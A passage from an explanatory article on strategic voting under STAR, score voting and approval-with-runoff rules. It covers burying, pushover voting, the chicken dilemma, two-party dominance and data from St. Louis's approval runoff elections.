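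### A counterexample is not a strategy

Advocates of STAR raised a different objection, that Smith's example gave voters no usable rule for deciding when a dishonest ballot is worth casting (Frohnmayer, 2018, *Revisiting RangeVoting's page on STAR Voting*). In the same discussion, Shentrup asked for any general strategy that beats honesty. Smith answered that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem goes a long way towards proving that honesty is not the best strategy, and Shentrup replied that a theorem doesn't supply a rule of thumb.

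The theorem is also weak support for the claim about reversal, because it does not directly cover star ballots. Gibbard's broader theorem does, but it would hold even if the best ballot always kept the voter's true order and only changed the gaps between scores. Smith's 15 ballots support the claim better than either theorem.

Smith suggested a rule but did not test it. The voter picks the two candidates most likely to come second and third on stars, and gives one the top rating and the other the bottom. This identifies the race in which stars matter if the leader is safe. But Smith adapted it from a more general rule that keeps those two candidates in the voter's honest order. In the 15-voter example, that order would give F 5 stars and S none, and elect H.

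Shentrup's challenge has an answer if the strategy may keep the true order. Ciaran Dougherty, another participant, recommended giving the favourite 5 and the least liked candidate 0, and scoring the others just below the top or just above the bottom, depending on whether they threaten the favourite. That is close to the 5-4-1-0 ballot derived earlier. Nobody in the discussion offered a comparably simple rule for betraying a favourite.

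### Burying a rival and raising a pushover

In the other kind of reversal, the voter still gives the favourite a 5. Burying means rating a strong rival below candidates the voter likes less. Pushover voting means raising a weak opponent's score to get that opponent into the runoff, where the favourite can win easily. The two usually go together because the weak opponent has to take the strong rival's place in the runoff.

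Take the usual voter, who values A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0, and suppose that A is certain to be a finalist. If A would beat B with probability $p_B$ and C with probability $p_C$, a runoff against B is worth $3 + 2p_B$ to the voter and a runoff against C is worth $5p_C$. The voter should want C in the runoff if

$$5p_C > 3 + 2p_B$$

If A has an even chance of beating B, A must have more than an 80 per cent chance against C for burying B to help. If A has only a 25 per cent chance against B, the threshold falls to 70 per cent. The best ballot is then 5-0-4, which puts C as far ahead of B as possible while keeping the voter's runoff vote for A over C. Reversing B and C does not affect the runoff because they cannot both be finalists. If the voter valued B at 4, the 80 per cent threshold would rise to 90 per cent, so burying suits voters who care little for the candidate they bury.

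Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The Effect of Approval Balloting on Strategic Voting under Alternative Decision Rules*, looked at approval voting combined with procedures that have more than one stage. They found that some of these procedures encourage voters to approve a candidate while leaving off one they like better, although most strategic voting consisted of approving fewer candidates. According to the Equal Vote Coalition's summary, burying pays in a multistage election only if the voter holds three beliefs:

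1. The favourite can reach the runoff.
2. The favourite can beat a third or lower choice there.
3. The favourite might not beat the second choice there.

These are the same conditions as in the formula, where A is certain of a place, $p_C$ is high and $p_B$ is not. The voter must be very confident of the first two.

A voter can hold the third belief and still be very confident of the first, because the first round adds up stars and the runoff counts how many voters prefer each finalist. In the twelve-voter election at the start, B led on stars by 49 to 30 and lost the runoff, so B's supporters could have been quite sure that B would reach the runoff but quite unsure that B would win. The Coalition argues that nobody can be in this position under STAR. It reasons that a favourite who might lose to the second choice must be competing for the second place in the runoff, so stars for a worse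 candidate could keep the favourite out.

### What a burying faction risks

One ballot can bury a rival only if the race for a runoff place is within a few stars. Factions can try it when the race is less close, but they need more discipline. *Approval Voting is better without runoffs* (2023) uses an electorate of 100 to argue against adding a runoff to approval voting.

 *Approval Voting is better without runoffs* gives only the voters' orders of preference. With ratings added, and with the letters A and C exchanged to match the voter above, the honest ballots might be:

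| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total stars** | **255** | **340** | **225** |

B would beat either rival, and A would beat C. A's 35 supporters therefore want C in the runoff instead of B.

| What the voters do | A | B | C | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates honestly | 255 | 340 | 225 | B beats A, 65 to 35 |
| A's supporters vote 5-0-0 | 255 | 235 | 225 | B beats A, 65 to 35 |
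| A's supporters vote 5-0-1 | 255 | 235 | 260 | A beats C, 55 to 45 |
| A's supporters vote 5-0-1 and C's supporters give B 4 stars | 255 | 280 | 260 | C beats B, 80 to 20 |

A's supporters cannot elect A here by bullet voting, but they can by also giving C one star. At least 29 of the 35 must do this, because with 28, B still reaches the runoff and wins. If C's supporters rate B one star higher than expected, as in the last row, A drops to third and the 35 ballots that put C above B elect C, the candidate those voters like least.

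### FairVote's objection

FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, made burying central to its case against STAR. Penrose and Richie (2017), writing for FairVote, used that year's French presidential election as an example. Polls showed Emmanuel Macron beating each of the other leading candidates head to head, so their supporters had a reason to keep him out of a runoff. Penrose and Richie argued that a supporter of the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon would give Mélenchon 5 stars, Macron 0, and 4 to each of the others who might overtake Macron.

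That ballot puts Mélenchon only one star ahead of each of those others. He came fourth in the real first round, so they were also his rivals for a place in the runoff, and the first of the three beliefs does not hold. Penrose and Richie note that in a runoff between two candidates it rates at 4, the ballot counts for neither. They also judge it by whether it helps Mélenchon win. A voter who quite liked Macron would have to weigh that benefit against a greater chance of electing a president they disliked.

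Their second example is an incumbent, I, who is the first choice of 40 per cent of voters and faces several challengers. The challengers' supporters give I a 0 and each other's candidates 4s and 5s, and I misses the runoff. This is burying only if I is those supporters' second choice. If they prefer every challenger to I, their ballots keep their true order.

The Equal Vote Coalition replied that the tactic needs opposing factions to cooperate in dishonesty, and that whichever faction votes honestly gains an advantage. This holds in an example with two equal challengers, X and Y. Let 30 voters rate X 5, I 3 and Y 0, and another 30 rate Y 5, I 3 and X 0. The remaining 40 give I 5 stars, and half of them give X 2 and half give Y 2. A faction that buries I gives its own candidate 5, the other challenger 4 and I 0. The table shows the result and its value to X's supporters.

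| | Y's supporters are honest | Y's supporters bury I |
|---|---|---|
| **X's supporters are honest** | I wins, worth 3 | X wins, worth 5 |
| **X's supporters bury I** | Y wins, worth 0 | X and Y tie, worth 2.5 |

X's supporters do better by voting honestly in both columns. If they alone bury I, their 4s lift Y to 310 stars while X stays at 190, and their ballots then help Y beat I by 60 to 40 in the runoff. In the earlier example, by contrast, A was already ahead of the pushover, and burying worked until C's supporters changed their ratings. The Coalition's reply therefore answers FairVote's scenario of several evenly matched challengers, but it doesn't cover a single faction with a strong candidate.

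### The criterion each side prefers

FairVote objects more broadly that STAR fails later-no-harm, the criterion that supporting additional candidates can never hurt a voter's favourite. Penrose and Richie expect this to lead voters to bullet vote. Instant-runoff voting passes later-no-harm because it counts a ballot's second choice only after eliminating the first, but it fails favourite betrayal. Wolk and colleagues state that no proposed non-random rule passes both criteria when there are more than two candidates. Dempsey calls failing both "actually also desirable", arguing that a rule can then limit the damage from each.

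Under STAR, support for a second candidate can harm a favourite who was on course to win, contrary to the Equal Vote Coalition's claim that this can happen only if the favourite had little chance anyway. Suppose that before the last ballot the totals are A 60, B 39 and C 40, and that A would beat C in the runoff but lose to B by several votes. A is then 20 stars ahead and on course to win. If the last voter casts an honest 5-3-0 ballot, B rises to 42 and enters the runoff, and A loses. If the voter casts a 5-0-0 ballot instead, C stays in second place and A wins.

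How often voters would meet and recognise such situations is a separate question. In Wolk and colleagues' simulations, favourite betrayal and burying both hurt voters more than they helped on average. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* found little evidence, in a survey of Brazil's 2018 presidential election, that voters backed weak opponents to help their favourites in a later round. The Equal Vote Coalition (2018) considers burying unlikely to spread because it is "very risky".

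Neither side had evidence from competitive STAR elections when they debated this. FairVote (2017) has since revised its article to take no position on STAR ballot measures, and would like private associations to try the method first. The Coalition answered that only public elections could settle the question, because private associations lack the serious campaigns and published results that FairVote says a real test requires.

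## When whole groups exaggerate

One voter who exaggerates almost never changes the result of a large election, but a group of voters who exaggerate in the same way can change it by a wide margin. The simplest case is one-sided strategy, in which one candidate's supporters exaggerate while the other side rates honestly. Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B and C, and everybody puts C last.

| Voters | A | B | C |
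|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 45 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total stars** | **410** | **390** | **0** |

A wins under score voting by 20 stars and wins the STAR runoff by 55 to 45. If B's 45 supporters all lower A from 3 to 0, A's total falls to 275, B's stays at 390, and score voting elects B. Seven of them would have been enough, since together they would take 21 stars off A's total.

STAR still elects A. The finalists are the same, and each of those 45 ballots already counted as a full vote for B in the runoff, so lowering A's score further gives B no more runoff votes.

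Under score voting, A's supporters can respond by lowering B to 0. If all 55 do so, A wins 275 to 225, but if fewer than 39 do, B still wins. When both sides exaggerate fully, score voting elects the candidate preferred by more voters, so B's supporters, who are the minority, win only if too few of A's supporters exaggerate.

### How few exaggerators it takes

Jameson Quinn, the statistician who wrote the STAR paper with Wolk and Ogren, proposed a simple model of one-sided strategy, which Smith (2011) solved in *Median-based range voting is "twice as resistant to 1-sided strategy"*. The model has two candidates, and honest ratings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest voter therefore rates the preferred candidate at two-thirds and the other at one-third, on average. A voter who exaggerates to 1 and 0 widens that gap from one-third to 1.

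If the honest split is 55 to 45, the leader's advantage per voter is a tenth of one-third. Exaggerators on the losing side outweigh it once they number more than 5 per cent of the electorate, or one in nine of that side. In this model the number needed is always half the gap between the two sides, so a losing side with less than 25 per cent of the electorate is too small to change the result. Changing the result takes twice as many exaggerators under a rule that compares median ratings as under one that compares averages.

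Darlington gives a much more alarming example, with 999 voters spread along a left–right line. A is at the centre and B a little to one side, so 551 voters prefer A and 448 prefer B. Honest voters rate each candidate by distance. Since A and B are close together, no honest ballot separates them by more than 0.26 points, while an exaggerated one separates them by more than 3. Darlington finds that any nine of B's supporters, about 1 per cent of all voters, can overturn A's ten-point lead by exaggerating.

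Both models count a ballot as honest even if it leaves the ends of the scale unused. Under the proportional rule, every ballot in a two-candidate race is already 5-0, so nobody can exaggerate. The models therefore apply to races in which other candidates take the ends of the scale, as C does above, or in which voters rate candidates on absolute merit.

Darlington also notes that counting how many voters rated each candidate higher would give the same winner with or without the exaggeration. STAR's runoff counts votes this way. Smith credits Quinn with pointing out this advantage and accepts that it might make STAR better than plain score voting in practice. But Smith adds that the runoff gives this protection only if both rivals reach it.

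### A near-copy of the rival

Suppose a fourth candidate, B′, resembles B but is slightly less popular. A's 55 supporters give B′ a 3, the same score they give B, and B's 45 supporters give B′ a 4.

| What the voters do | A | B | B′ | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates honestly | 410 | 390 | 345 | A beats B, 55 to 45 |
| B's supporters lower A to 0 | 275 | 390 | 345 | B beats B′, 45 to 0 |
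| A's supporters also rate B 1 and B′ 0 | 275 | 280 | 180 | A beats B, 55 to 45 |

In the second row, exaggeration works under STAR too. A drops to third, both finalists come from B's side, and A's 55 supporters abstain in the runoff because they rated both finalists equally. B's supporters don't have to tie A with C. If they all lower A to 1 instead of 0, A still misses the runoff with 320 stars, and their ballots keep their true order. If they lower A to 0, at least 22 of the 45 must do so, compared with seven under score voting.

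In the third row, A's supporters defend A by rating B 1 and B′ 0, which puts A back in the runoff, where their majority elects A. They can also use a milder defence, leaving B at 3 and lowering only B′ to 1. The totals are then 275 for A, 390 for B and 235 for B′, and A wins again, because A needs to outscore only one of the two rivals to reach the runoff.

A's supporters would have to lower their ratings of B and B′ before knowing whether B's supporters will exaggerate. Doing so does them no harm here, because C has no chance and A wins anyway if B's supporters are honest. If C were a serious contender, lowering B and B′ would make it easier for C to reach the runoff, and A's supporters might reasonably prefer to leave their ratings unchanged.

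A near-copy of B can also keep A out of the runoff even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose A's 55 supporters honestly rate both B and B′ 4, and B's 45 supporters honestly rate A 2. A then has 365 stars, B 445 and B′ 400, so the runoff is again between B and B′. On Wikipedia's *Talk:STAR voting*, Markus Schulze, the inventor of a ranked voting method, objected that STAR violates independence of clones, the principle that adding a near-copy of a candidate should not change whether the winner is one of those two or someone else.

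The Equal Vote Coalition says STAR has no "actionable" strategy because strategic voting would require a close three-way race and impossibly accurate polls. It adds that if one side tried a strategy en masse, the other could do the same. In the near-copy example, however, A led B′ by 65 stars, so the race was not close to a three-way tie, and B's supporters needed to know only that A was their main rival. The Coalition's point about the other side doing the same holds up better, because A's supporters did have a way to counter the strategy.

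Penrose and Richie, writing for FairVote, objected that STAR favors voters who understand its tactics over those who simply follow the ballot instructions. STAR doesn't favor them in the three-candidate race above, because the size of the gap between A and B doesn't affect the runoff. It does when B′ is also in the race, unless A's supporters understand the tactics too.

### Allies who share an opponent

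Exaggeration can also divide a majority. Suppose 40 voters rate C 5 and the other candidates 0. The other 60 voters want to stop C, but 33 rate A 5, B 4 and C 0, while 27 rate B 5, A 4 and C 0.

Each of the two allied factions can help its own candidate by lowering its scores for the other's, but if both lower them too much, C wins. Quinn calls this the chicken dilemma, after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Another name is the Burr dilemma, after Aaron Burr, who tied with his ally Thomas Jefferson in the US presidential election of 1800.

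| The 33 rate B | The 27 rate A | Totals (A, B, C) | Score voting elects | STAR runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 273, 267, 200 | A | A beats B, 33 to 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 192, 267, 200 | B | B beats C, 60 to 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 192, 168, 200 | C | A beats C, 60 to 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 165, 168, 200 | C | B beats C, 60 to 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 192, 135, 200 | C | A beats C, 60 to 40 |
| 0 | 0 | 165, 135, 200 | C | C beats A, 40 to 33 |

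If both factions lower their ally to 1, score voting elects C, whom 60 of the 100 voters like least. Under STAR, one of the allies still reaches the runoff and gets the other faction's votes because of that single star. Voters who give their ally 1 instead of 0 to keep a say in the runoff therefore also protect the coalition. If both factions give their ally 0, C also wins under STAR, because B's 27 supporters have no vote between A and C.

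The smaller faction can still gain by defecting alone. If the 27 lower A to 1 while the 33 honestly give B 4, A misses the runoff and B wins. The 33 can prevent this by also lowering B to 1, but if the 27 then lower A to 0, A falls to 165 stars, three fewer than B, and B wins again. If the 33 respond by lowering B to 0, C wins. Under STAR, the two factions still face a game of chicken, now over whether to give an ally one star or none.

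STAR also makes defection harder by requiring more voters to take part. Starting from honest ballots, B's supporters can win under score voting if two of them lower A to 0, because A leads B by only 6 stars. Under STAR, A has to fall behind C, so 19 of B's 27 supporters must lower A to 0.

Quinn (2018), in *5 general voting pathologies*, considers this difference decisive. If two allied candidates, A and B, are exactly tied under approval voting, one defector is enough to elect A. Two defectors on the other side then elect B, and defections keep growing until C wins. Quinn calls this version of the dilemma "slippery". In a non-slippery version, a few defectors achieve nothing, and Quinn expects people to punish a faction that defects in large numbers, which would bring both sides back to cooperation. This expectation is a guess about human nature, and it assumes that the same factions meet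 again.

Score voting is less fragile than the first and last rows might suggest. If both factions lower their ally only to 2, A still beats C by 219 to 200. Smith (2013) makes this point in *Range voting (also called "Score voting"), Majority Judgment, and "Burr dilemma"*, comparing score voting with approval voting, where a voter can only support an ally fully or not at all, but concedes that partial lowering can still elect the common opponent. The 60 voters could also rule out a win for C by giving both allies 5 stars, for 300 each against C's 200. Wolk and colleagues value this guarantee because it means a majority can always win however many candidates it has. But voters who use it give up any say over which ally wins.

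Instant-runoff voting completely removes the incentive to defect. B has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first, so if the 27 rank A second, A beats C by 60 to 40. If they rank nobody after B, C wins instead. The drawback is that instant runoff treats voters who hide their support for A the same as voters who have none. Suppose the 27 really don't care whether A or C wins, and C's supporters slightly prefer B to A. B would then beat A by 67 to 33 and C by 60 to 40 head-to-head, but instant runoff still eliminates B first and elects C.

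Quinn's *A voting theory primer for rationalists* (2018) calls this problem the centre squeeze, and argues that no rule can fully solve the chicken dilemma without creating a centre squeeze. It therefore claims only that STAR minimises the dilemma.

### Smith's worry about two-party dominance

In the examples so far, the runoff protects a majority against exaggeration by others. Smith worries that everyone might exaggerate about the same two candidates. In Smith's example, A and B are the major-party candidates, and C is an outsider both sides like.

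| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 49 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **Total stars** | **255** | **245** | **400** |

Score voting elects C by a wide margin. Under STAR, C and A go to the runoff and A wins, 51 to 49. Smith fears that this result would reinforce itself. Voters who expect a major party to win would put all their effort into that contest, which would guarantee that a major party wins.

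The idea comes from *A theory of 2-party domination* (Smith 2009). In "naive exaggeration," a voter gives one of the two most likely winners the top rating and the other the bottom rating, and leaves the rest of the ballot unchanged. Smith proposes that a voting rule will tend to lock a country into two parties if it always elects one of those two candidates when everyone votes this way. The looser of the theory's two tests lets other candidates share the top rating, and the stricter one does not.

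With three candidates, STAR fails the stricter test. If a majority gives 5 stars to A alone and the rest give A 0 and B 5, then A must have more stars than B. A therefore reaches the runoff, where a majority votes for A against either opponent.

Smith gives several reasons why the outcome might be better in practice:

- STAR passes the looser test. If enough of A's supporters raise C to 5, C wins. In this example two are enough, because the runoff is then tied at 49 and C has more stars.
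- A fourth candidate can also help. If the 51 rate another outsider, D, 4 and the 49 rate D 3, the totals are 255 for A, 245 for B, 400 for C and 351 for D. C and D take both places in the runoff, and C wins. The near-copy that shut out a majority's favourite in the earlier example does the same here, but to Smith's satisfaction.
- Smith expects STAR to be less prone to two-party dominance than instant-runoff voting, though perhaps more prone than score voting.

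The theory has little proof behind it. Smith cites Australia, estimating that voters exaggerate their preference between the two major parties on about 85 per cent of ranked ballots, but the 2009 page marks that figure as still needing a citation. Smith also concedes that a real test would require trying many voting rules in many countries for 200 years. Most Australian voters have to rank every candidate without ties, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people would vote with stars.

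Exaggeration may not be the cause of A's victory. A 5-0-4 ballot is honest for anyone who likes A best and values C four-fifths of the way from B to A. If all 51 voters feel that way, A wins because a majority prefers A. If some of them prefer C, they scored A above their favourite. Any one of them could have elected C by giving C 5 and A 4, which would have tied the runoff at 50 votes each and let C win on stars.

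Shentrup answered Smith along these lines in 2014, when they first discussed the method. He argued that a Green voter afraid of the Republicans might raise the Democrat to 5 but had no reason to lower the Green. Smith replied that on a very fine scale such a voter could rate Nader 9, Gore 8.99999 and Bush 0, which keeps the true order and gives Gore almost the full advantage over Bush. Smith doubted that a scale of 0 to 9 was fine enough, or that many voters would think of voting this way. On STAR's scale the equivalent is 5-4-0, which gives Gore four-fifths of the full advantage over Bush in the scoring round and all of it in the runoff.

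The choice between C and A raises the same question that Smith and Frohnmayer disagreed about over Nader and Bush. Here C would leave all 100 voters fairly happy, while A would please 51 and give 49 their worst result. In the 2009 version, two groups each want to destroy the other, and Smith asks whether a middle course that both find attractive must always lose because one group has a slight majority. The case for A is again that a majority prefers A to C.

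Darlington adds a practical argument against overriding a majority. People who see that their candidate lost despite having more supporters will suspect the other side of exaggerating, and will exaggerate next time themselves. In Smith's example, this would work for A's supporters. If 37 of them lower C from 4 to 0, A wins under score voting too, and if all 51 do, A wins even if all of B's supporters give C 5. So score voting elects C only as long as A's supporters are willing to compromise. Under STAR, A wins without their exaggerating, and they can still compromise by rating C 5.

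### Whether one side exaggerates more than the other

In 2013 Quinn argued that one-sided strategy would happen predictably, because polarising candidates tend to have polarised supporters. A radical's followers refuse to support anyone else, while other voters are more willing to compromise. Quinn illustrated this on a scale of 0 to 100, with X as the radical.

| Voters | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
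| 40 | 100 | 0 (honestly 50) | 0 |
| 9 | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 0 |
| 49 | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| **Total** | **5,050** | **4,550** | **4,900** |

Score voting elects X. If the first 40 voters had given Y an honest 50, Y would have won with 6,550 points. Quinn was defending majority judgment, which elects Y even with the exaggerated ballots, in an exchange a year before anyone proposed STAR. But STAR can fail against one-sided strategy on the same ballots, even without a near-copy candidate. With honest ratings, Y and X reach the runoff, and Y wins 51 to 49. With the exaggerated ratings, Z replaces Y in the runoff and loses to X 51 to 49. This works only if at least 34 of the 40 exaggerate. Z's supporters can undo it if 15 of them raise Y from 75 to 99, which still leaves Z as their first choice.

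Smith doubted that "polarizing" had a clear meaning outside such simple examples. Smith also knew of no evidence that one-sided exaggeration had ever happened between two major rivals, but added that "we do not know much on that question". In 2018, after about 20 years of looking, Smith was still unconvinced. As a fallback, Smith reported in *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)* that score voting still outperformed its ranked rivals in simulations built to make one side more strategic.

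One side's voters may exaggerate somewhat more than the other's. Darlington suggests that voters may be more inclined to exaggerate if they expect their candidate to come second, if their candidate promises them a large benefit such as a tax cut, or if the opponent's idealistic programme repels the most selfish voters, who are also the most likely to vote strategically. Only the first reason applies to almost every election, and a campaign that publishes its poll results may remove it by alarming the leader's supporters too. None of these reasons is evidence that the difference is large.

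Smith's failure to find an example isn't strong evidence either, because few contested elections have used score ballots. *Honesty and Strategy in real-world voters* reports that about three-quarters of the score ballots in a 2004 exit poll were plainly not strategic, but it doesn't report how the rest were split between Bush's and Kerry's supporters. In the 2018 discussion that Frohnmayer opened, another STAR campaigner, Sara Wolf, told Smith that there was not yet any real-world data on strategic voting under these methods.

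To measure one-sided exaggeration, researchers would have to ask each side's voters separately what they think of the rival candidate and compare the answers with the ratings they gave. More ballots alone would not be enough. In Quinn's example, the 40 zeros for Y would look the same if those voters really detested Y.

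## When the runoff is a separate election

STAR infers each voter's choice between the finalists from ratings that the voter may have picked for other reasons. Some rules instead let voters choose between the finalists in a separate election. Under what Smith calls "range + (genuine) runoff", voters rate the candidates as in score voting, and the two with the highest totals advance to a second election at a later date. STAR is the one-ballot version of this rule. Approval voting plus a runoff works the same way, with approvals in place of ratings, and St. Louis has used it for city elections since 2021.

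With only two candidates left, voting for the preferred one can only help the voter, so voting honestly is the best strategy. The voter can also choose between two finalists they rated equally in the first round.

### The fifth star stops costing anything

Under STAR, the runoff part of a ballot's expected gain depends on whether the ballot rates i above j. In a separate runoff it depends only on which of them the voter prefers:

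$$E[b] = \sum_i b_i\,\sigma_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } ij} r_{ij}\,|u_i - u_j|$$

The second sum no longer contains the ratings, so it is the same for every first-round ballot. The first sum is linear in the ratings, as in plain score voting. The voter should therefore give each candidate 5 stars if $\sigma_i$ is positive and 0 if it is negative.

The voter in this example values A at 5, B at 3 and C at 0. The race is the earlier one, with $\sigma_B = 0.6$, $r_{AB} = 0.5$ and no chance of a runoff between B and C.

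| Rating of B | Gain under STAR | Gain with a separate runoff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In STAR, giving the fifth star loses this voter a runoff vote, but with a separate runoff it doesn't. The two systems also differ at the bottom of the scale. With $\sigma_B = -0.6$ and $r_{BC} = 0.5$, and leaving out the A–B runoff, STAR makes 1 star for B better than none, by 0.9 to 0. With a separate runoff, 0 stars is better, by 1.5 to 0.9. With a separate runoff, a strategic voter has no use for the ratings in between, so a 0–5 scale gives that voter no advantage over an approval ballot.

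This assumes that the voter returns for the runoff. A voter who might stay home should reduce the second sum accordingly, but the reduction is equal for every first-round ballot, so the best ballot does not change.

A separate runoff also makes it less risky for a group to give two candidates the same score. In the 100-voter election where 30 people gave both A and B 5 stars, STAR elected B, although 60 voters preferred A. In a separate runoff, A would win 60 to 40 if everyone returned. If all the other voters returned, A would need only 11 of those 30 to win. The chicken dilemma is also less severe with a separate runoff. When the 33 supporters of A and the 27 supporters of B gave each other's candidate 0, STAR elected C, whom both groups opposed, by 40 to 33. In a separate runoff, B's supporters could vote for A, who would need only 8 of them to win.

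A separate runoff can't include a candidate who failed to qualify for it, though. Where exaggeration put B and the near-copy B′ in the runoff, A's 55 supporters would still have only those two to choose from.

Smith also expects a separate runoff to rescue the compromise candidate C in the earlier election where STAR elects A by 51 to 49. Smith argues that C would win a real second round, because people would vote honestly after weeks of coverage comparing C with A. For that to happen, at least two of the 51 must prefer C. (In Smith's simulations, the second round improved on plain score voting only when more than about three-quarters of voters were strategic.)

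### Pushovers become safer

Pushover voting means helping a weak opponent into the runoff so that the voter's favourite can beat them. It appeals to voters in the same circumstances as under STAR, but the consequences of a misjudgment are different.

Suppose that each star for C is worth 0.2 to the voter and each star for B is worth −0.2, but there is some risk that A misses the runoff and B meets C, with $r_{BC} = 0.2$. Under STAR, the pushover ballot 5-0-4 gains 0.8 in the scoring round but loses 0.6 because it counts for C against B in the runoff, for a net value of 0.2. The order-preserving ballot 5-1-0 is worth 0.4, so it is the better choice. With a separate runoff, the voter can support B against C regardless of the first ballot, so 5-0-5 is worth 1.6, while 5-1-0 is still worth 0.4. Betraying a favourite also becomes safer, because a voter who gave the favourite 0 can still vote for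 them in the runoff.

In the earlier example of a burying faction, the strategy backfired under STAR because the ballots of A's 35 supporters counted for C against B. In a separate runoff, those 35 would vote for B, who would beat C 55 to 45. B also wins when everybody rates honestly, so the failed strategy would have left them no worse off.

If the plot succeeds, C could still beat A in the runoff. Delemazure, Lang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approval with Runoff* that between rounds, eliminated candidates bargain over their support, the finalists debate on television, and many voters reconsider whether to vote. A 55–45 lead for A over C could disappear in that time. The survey of Brazil's two-round election found little sign of pushover voting, so the incentive may matter less than the arithmetic suggests.

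A second round might also make manipulation harder to plan. *Manipulation Complexity of Same-System Runoff Elections* (Fitzsimmons, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) studies runoffs among candidates who tie for first place. One of the rules it covers gives a point to each candidate in the top half of a voter's ranking. Without a runoff, a computer can quickly work out whether one voter who knows all the other ballots can make a chosen candidate win. With a runoff, the problem is NP-complete whether or not people vote again, which means that no fast method is likely to solve every case. The difficulty comes from having many candidates. With three or four, the voter could try every possible ballot.

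### Choosing the finalists from approvals

Sending the two most approved candidates to the final is only one option. Delemazure and colleagues treat approval with runoff as a family of rules that differ in how they pick the two finalists, and they compare what happens when a near-copy of a candidate enters. For example, an election might have 13 voters: two approve only A, one approves only B, and ten approve both but prefer B. B wins the final 11 to 2. A new candidate, A′, then enters, and voters approve A′ whenever they approve A.

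| Way of choosing the pair | A and A′ | A and B | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals in total | 24 | 23 | A against A′ |
| Most voters who approve at least one | 12 | 13 | B beats A, 11 to 2 |

The second method, Chamberlin–Courant, protects B because a near-copy of A adds no new voters to the pair. But an extra approval can hurt the candidate who receives it. If a voter who approved only B also approves A, B no longer adds that voter to the pair. C may then replace B in the final, and unlike B, C may be able to beat A.

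No method in the family avoids every problem. Delemazure and colleagues prove that none can be fully immune to near-copies and also meet a mild condition of common sense. The condition is that B must not win if every voter prefers A to B and at least one approves A but not B. Three voters are enough for the proof:

1. One voter approves only A. The other two approve A and B and prefer B, who wins 2 to 1.
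2. Add a near-copy, A′. B must still win, so the final must pair B with one of the copies. Call that one A.
3. Now suppose that the last two voters prefer A′ to B, and B to A. The approvals are the same as before, so the final is still A against B, and B wins.
4. All three voters prefer A′ to B, and the first approves A′ but not B. The rule has therefore broken the condition.

The difficulty is that the first round collects only approvals, and a voter's preference between two approved candidates appears only if those two meet.

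A second theorem concerns a weak requirement about strategy, that a voter who approves none of the winners should never be able to get an approved candidate among them by voting differently. No rule in the family meets both this requirement and the common-sense condition. Of the rules that Delemazure and colleagues examined, the only one that meets the requirement treats every possible pair as a final, so the approvals have no effect. Like Gibbard's theorem, this result shows that an opportunity for strategic voting exists in some election, but not how often voters would find one.

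The method used to choose the two finalists would have mattered in France. Delemazure and colleagues applied several methods to approval ballots from experiments during the 2017 presidential election, weighted to match the national vote. In the two samples from Crolles, the two most approved candidates were Emmanuel Macron and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, but Chamberlin–Courant chose Macron and Marine Le Pen, the actual finalists. In the 2002 data, every method chose Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin, but the actual runoff was between Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen.

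### St. Louis

St. Louis uses approval voting, the simplest method, and its two most approved candidates go to a second round about five weeks later. Voters adopted this system in November 2020 with 68 per cent in favour, according to Ballotpedia's *St. Louis, Missouri, Proposition D, Approval Voting Initiative (November 2020)*. The first-round figures below come from approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021), *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025). The second-round figures come from Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)* and *City elections in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*.

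| Race | Candidates | First-round ballots | Approvals per ballot | Second-round votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor, 2021 | 4 | 44,571 | 1.56 | 58,350 |
| Mayor, 2025 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.40 | 50,137 |
| Comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.23 | 49,165 |

In the 2025 race for mayor, 67 per cent of voters approved one candidate, 26 per cent approved two, and fewer than 7 per cent approved more. Across 38 races, the average was 1.3 approvals per ballot, according to approval.vote. A voter who approves one candidate may like only that candidate, may be protecting a favourite, or may be used to voting for one person, and the ballots don't show which.

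The 2025 first-round figures limit how common pushover voting could have been. Cara Spencer led with 68 per cent approval, so her supporters could safely have used their other approvals to choose her runoff opponent. Tishaura Jones and Michael Butler were competing for that place, 2,911 approvals apart. But 61 per cent of Spencer's supporters approved nobody else, and only 13 per cent approved Jones, including some who presumably liked her.

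The same records show how many voters an automatic runoff would have left out. About 3,100 ballots approved both Spencer and Jones and about 2,600 approved neither, which together is 16 per cent of the total. Counting only the remaining ballots, Spencer would have beaten Jones with 71 per cent. In the actual second round she won with 64 per cent. Voters who had tied the two may account for some of the difference, and so may the people who voted only in April. (The comparison is unfair to STAR, whose six ratings leave more room to separate finalists than an approval ballot does.)

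The second round drew more people than the first in all three races, by 31 to 46 per cent. St. Louis Public Radio's *Photos* (2025) puts turnout at about 26 per cent of registered voters in April 2025, up from less than 18 per cent in March. It is unclear from these totals how many March voters came back. Donna Baringer won the second round of the comptroller's race by 1,472 votes. About 15,500 more people voted in that round than in the first, so newcomers could easily have decided it. City of St. Louis' *Ordinance 72106*, which took effect in March 2026, puts to voters a proposal to extend the system to special elections for aldermen.

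### Voters who skip the final

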